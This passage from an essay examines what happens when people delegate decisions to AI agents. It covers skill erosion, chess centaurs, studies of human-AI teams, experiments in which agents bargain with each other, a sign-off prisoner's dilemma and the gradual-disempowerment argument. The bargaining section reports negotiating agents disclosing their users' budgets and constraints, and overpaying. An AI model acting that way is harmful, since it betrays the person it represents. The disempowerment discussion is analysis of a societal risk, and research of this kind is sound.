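Losing the skill of doing her tax return is fairly safe, because she can switch to another program next year and the tax office will look at the result, though it probably looks harder for underpayments than overpayments. Losing the skill of choosing a fund is riskier, because nobody without a stake in the choice checks it for her, and she can't see a bad result for decades.

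Giving up a skill can also harm people who didn't choose it. Sungu and colleagues have since run an experiment on teachers who used AI, described in FutureEd's *From the Field*. Students of teachers who relied on it scored lower, and the drop was largest where the teacher had been weaker to begin with. The study is a draft that hasn't been peer reviewed, but it is evidence against the idea that delegation helps most when people are bad at the task.

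A supervisor can probably give up the ability to do the work as long as she keeps some ability to judge it. Debugging is the clearest example, since programmers need it to catch an AI's mistakes and it declined most in Shen and Tamkin's trial. For the pension saver, four skills seem worth the effort.

| Skill | What it means for her pension | How she could keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting that something is wrong | Noticing that her fund charges 1% when similar ones charge 0.2% | Read one statement a year before the agent summarises it |
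| Understanding a few basic ideas | Knowing that charges add up, and that funds with higher expected returns can also fall further | Have the agent explain one idea after each big decision |
| Doing a simple version alone | Picking a tolerable fund from a list | Choose before she sees the agent's recommendation, then compare |
| Knowing how good she is | Not mistaking the agent's record for her own | Write down her unaided choices and look at them a year later |

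The third row copies the grandmasters' routine of committing to a move before seeing AlphaZero's. It also lets her experience being wrong, which the programmers with an assistant mostly did not. The last row is there because even the best students in the Turkish experiment overestimated what they had learned.

None of these experiments tested whether people with these skills catch more of an agent's mistakes, so the list is an inference from how people learn. A good test would train half of a group of pension savers this way for a year, then have every saver's agent recommend one plainly overpriced fund and compare how many people in each half noticed.

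The retired actuary already has all four skills. The doctors' studies covered months or a couple of years, so they don't show whether she will still have those skills after ten years of letting her agent switch funds. She could find out by choosing a fund herself every spring.

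## Competing with people who delegate more: chess teams and bargaining agents

The retired actuary can spend a morning choosing her own fund because she has no rivals. Someone whose rival does better by handing everything to an agent has to do the same or accept losing more often. Chess players faced this choice long before personal agents existed, and their results are easy to compare.

### Chess with a computer at hand

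In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, met Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, for six games in which both men could consult a computer. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, Kasparov used the program Fritz 5, Topalov used ChessBase 7.0, and both had databases of past games. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at fast chess without computers a month earlier. Kasparov later wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

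In 2005 the Playchess website held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mix of people and computers. Grandmasters entered with strong programs, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. Kasparov credited their method of steering the programs and concluded that weak players with a good method could beat both a strong computer and strong players with a worse method. The tournaments continued, and ChessBase's *$16,000 Freestyle tournament begins on Friday* (2006) announced the third. For years, people cited the amateurs' win as evidence that a person and a machine together would beat a machine alone.

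The advantage didn't last. In a large freestyle event in 2017, an engine (a chess-playing program) came first on its own, and the best team of human and engine came third. That is only one tournament, but ratings suggest the same thing. The standard formula gives a player rated d points below the opponent an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best engines now have ratings of about 3,600. The two lists aren't strictly comparable, but with a gap of 700 points, Carlsen would be expected to score less than two points in a hundred games. A player that far behind may sometimes be right to overrule the engine, but he has no reliable way to tell when. People probably stopped improving on the engines' play some time between 2005 and 2017.

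Correspondence chess, in which players take days over each move, still allows engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by a veteran player, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. The essay's author won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, when the engines the public could buy were too weak to matter much. Today most games between leading players are draws. One recent final used Chess960, which shuffles the starting position so that players can't rely on known openings. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* reports that the seven-player event ran from August 2022 to June 2026 and still needed an extra tie-break. Some correspondence players believe their choice of which lines the engine should explore still matters, but if so, it rarely matters enough to win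 a game.

Ordinary chess avoided this because its rules ban engines. Carlsen makes mistakes that a free phone app would catch, and people watch him anyway. The website Chess.com passed 200 million accounts in 2025. To enforce the ban, arbiters search players for phones, and websites look for cheats by comparing players' moves with an engine's. Because the ban covers everyone, no player has to choose between thinking for himself and having a chance to win.

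### When a person makes the result worse

Chess might be a special case, since few activities have such clear rules. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations (g).

| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
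|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

So the AI usually helped people, but when the person was worse than the AI, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both effects. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When they had to identify birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference.

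The same three researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find and analyse new studies, this time only of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments test the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each step, so individual entries may be wrong. Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. This fits the idea that people should do the parts they are better at, but the researchers warn that the link may not be causal.

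For someone competing through an agent, these results mean that checking its work can take time and also make the result worse. But the researchers mostly scored answers by a standard they chose themselves, so the experiments can't show whether a buyer got the house she wanted. She is most likely to judge better than the agent when the question is what she wants.

### Bargaining through agents

A few experiments have tested what happens when agents deal with one another. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the most lifelike one, a week-long market that Anthropic ran among 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each had $100 to spend. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the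 employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

Anthropic ran three other versions of the market whose deals didn't count. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. People with Opus completed about two more deals. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each more than a tenth of the average price of about $20. One seller's broken bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices.

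The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. They made these comparisons after Anthropic had shown them the results of all four markets, but a real user would see only her own deal.

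Letting people approve each deal would therefore have done little about prices, because they would have approved deals that looked fair to them. It would, however, have let one man stop his agent from buying the exact snowboard he already owned. The participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, and Anthropic sells the stronger model at a higher price, so larger and more independent trials would be useful.

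Simulations suggest that a weak agent can also cost people money on bigger purchases. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had AI models bargain over cars, electronics and houses. When a weaker model sold to a stronger one, it earned 9.5% less on average than a strong seller would have. Weaker buyers paid about 2% more, which would be $600 on a $30,000 car. Houses dominate these averages, the models are now old, and there were no human users who might have noticed a bad deal. Some of the buying agents told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the list price. Newer models still make similar mistakes; in *Loyal Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental.

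Buying the most powerful agent may not be enough to get a better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that in simulated supply-chain deals, more capable models created more total value, but the split depended heavily on which company had made each model. The weaker models made most of the unsafe agreements. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents can usually work out what the other side wants but fail to use this knowledge over several rounds of bargaining. If developers fix that weakness in some models before others, the gap between strong and weak agents could widen.

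Speed can matter even more than skill. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and building contractors, and the businesses' agents replied with offers. Every model tested chose the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a ten- to thirtyfold advantage. A contractor who reads each quote before it goes out would lose most of his work in such a market, even if his price were the lowest. Much of this happens because the customers' agents shop badly. If they waited an hour for all the quotes, most of the reward for speed would disappear.

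Delegation doesn't always hurt the people who hold back. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each, all using the same model: an adviser that suggested offers, a coach that commented on the player's own offers, and a delegate that acted for the player with no veto. Afterwards 44% preferred the adviser and only 19% the delegate, but groups outperformed earlier groups without AI only when the delegate was available. With it, they gained about 8 percentage points more of the maximum possible than the 54% baseline, though the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

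The delegate did better partly because people with the adviser ignored or changed many of its suggestions, usually towards smaller and safer trades. Turns also lasted only 60 seconds, and the AI used about ten of them, which put anyone who wanted time to think at a disadvantage. But players who never let the delegate make an offer did no worse than people in groups without AI, and possibly better. Trades could benefit both sides, so one player's gain didn't have to be another's loss.

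Unequal access to good agents is a separate worry. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes a shift from people competing with each other to their agents competing for them, which could favour whoever can pay for the best agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two remedies suggested by others: a basic service for everyone, and certificates that let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability. It also argues that agents could reduce a different inequality, the power that online platforms now have over their users.

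### The sign-off dilemma

Suppose two plumbers, Ana and Ben, compete for the same jobs, and each has an agent that writes quotes. If both read every quote before it goes out, each earns $300 a week. Reading catches mistakes that would cost each plumber $100 a week. If only one stops reading, that plumber gets quotes in first and takes $200 a week from the other. The table shows weekly earnings in hundreds of dollars, with Ana's first and Ben's second.

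| | Ben reads his quotes | Ben doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reads hers | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ana doesn't | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben reads his quotes, Ana earns 4 if she stops reading hers and 3 if she continues. If he doesn't, she earns 2 if she stops and 1 if she continues. She earns more by stopping in both cases, and so does he, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 by both reading. Both can foresee this and still be unable to prevent it alone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

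A rule that binds both Ana and Ben restores their earnings to 3 each. But if the rule requires a person to read every quote, Ana can secretly break it and earn 4, because nobody can tell from a quote whether anyone read it. It would be easier to have the booking site hold all quotes until six in the evening. Sending a quote quickly would then bring no advantage, and a plumber who stopped reading would only lose the 1 that her mistakes cost, so Ana and Ben would both keep reading.

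Whether there is a dilemma depends on the loss that the check prevents, L, and the amount a plumber takes from a slower rival by skipping it, A. In the table, L is 1 and A is 2. If one plumber drops the check, that plumber's earnings change by A − L, whatever the rival does. This leaves three possibilities.

- If L is larger than A, there is no dilemma. On big jobs where a wrong quote costs 3 a week, a plumber who stopped reading alone would earn 2 instead of 3, and both would keep reading without any rule.
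- If L is positive but smaller than A, both drop the check and both lose by it.
- If L is negative, because the person's changes make the quotes worse, both drop the check and both gain. A rule that made them read would cost them money.

The experiments on people working with AI suggest that some checks already belong in the last group. More will move there as agents improve, because L falls when an agent makes fewer mistakes. If L in the plumbers' case fell from 1 to 0.2, the temptation to stop reading would rise from 1 to 1.8, while a binding rule would save each plumber only 0.2. With the financial case for the rule this weak, a plumber would have to support it for other reasons, such as wanting to run her own business or doubting that the measured mistakes are the only ones.

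The numbers also rest on the assumption that Ana and Ben can't reach an agreement. Two plumbers in a small town might manage one, since each would soon notice if the other started answering within seconds, but thousands of strangers on a booking site couldn't.

### Losing influence without any agent disobeying

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that pressure of this kind could remove people's influence over whole societies, even if no AI system ever disobeys its owner. In their account, institutions serve people partly because of votes and consumer choice, but also because institutions have depended on people to do the work. Companies need employees, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

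If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people involved in its decisions falls behind one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Each step can look as harmless as Claude Code's move from permission prompts to automatic review. But an institution that no longer needs people has less reason to look after them. For example, a government funded by taxes on a few AI companies can ignore its citizens more safely than one funded by taxes on their wages. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that run without people can use their money to influence the laws and media that might have restrained them. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become permanent.

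People would still own the companies and elect the governments, so they could tax the profits and share them out, but the history of American shareholders counts against relying on this. Shareholders kept every legal right while managers picked the directors. Voters have sometimes done better. In 1847 the British Parliament limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours. John Fielden, who led the bill, owned a mill himself and wanted a law that bound every owner, because one who cut hours alone would have lost business to the others. But mill workers had bargaining power because the mills could not run without them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of power to disappear.

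A stronger reply is that loyal, capable agents would help people defend their influence. An agent could read every bill before Parliament, warn its principal about the ones that weaken her position, and find the other people who object. Organising has always taken ordinary people a lot of effort, and agents could greatly reduce it. This would deal with ignorance and effort, which are large parts of the problem. But companies and governments would have capable agents too, and the dilemma would remain. Ana and Ben understood their situation perfectly and still needed the booking site to enforce a rule.

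Others would say that results matter more than influence, and that people who are richer, healthier and freer from dull work have little to complain about. Many might accept less influence in return for those gains. But they would depend on the continued generosity of institutions that no longer needed them, and would have little power to object if it stopped.

I think Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the pressure exists, and a weaker case that societies will fail to resist it. Much depends on timing, because people can pass binding rules most easily while institutions still need their work and taxes, but the harm is hard to see then and the rules look like a needless expense.

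### Which decisions face rivals

Competitive pressure varies so much between decisions that it makes little sense to discuss it in general. The table sorts some common decisions by what someone else gains if the principal takes a day to think.

| Decision | What a rival gains from her delay | Pressure to drop the check |
|---|---|---|
| Marrying or naming a baby | Nothing | Very low |
| Choosing a medical treatment | Nothing | Very low |
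| Picking a pension fund | Nothing | Low |
| Booking a holiday | Sometimes the last cheap room | Moderate |
| Renting a flat | The flat | High |
| Hiring someone, or applying for a job | The best candidate, or an earlier place in the queue | High |
| Negotiating a price | Little from the delay, but better terms if she bargains worse than her agent | High |
| Short-term trading in shares | The price she wanted | Very high |

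Medical choices don't have the blanket legal protection that marriage has, but a patient who takes a week to decide on a non-urgent operation loses nothing to other patients, unless one of them takes the surgeon's slot. Her agent could book the slot at once while she decides, as long as she can cancel.

In hiring, the pressure to delegate comes from the number of applications as well as speed. A job applicant who writes ten careful letters competes with people whose agents send three hundred. Employers who receive thousands of applications then need agents to read them, and the careful letters may never reach a person. An employer could end this by capping applications or asking for something that takes an applicant's own time, such as a short conversation.

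In a negotiation, the principal can keep more control than the table suggests. She can set her lowest price beforehand and sign the final agreement, which takes an hour or so at the end. She doesn't have to approve each offer, which is where people in the chip game did badly. Delegating can also get her a worse deal when the other side is a person. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) notes that people tend to be less generous to AI counterparts in experimental games, so a landlord might give a better deal to a tenant who phones him herself.

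In share trading, the pressure to delegate depends on how long someone means to hold her shares. A trader who profits from price changes that last a fraction of a second can't approve each order, and firms in that business long ago stopped trying to. An investor who plans to hold for twenty years can wait until the weekend to approve a purchase.

Even when users aren't competing with anyone, the companies that make their agents are. A company whose agent asks a woman to read three pages about her father's care may lose her to a competitor whose agent settles the matter with a single tap.
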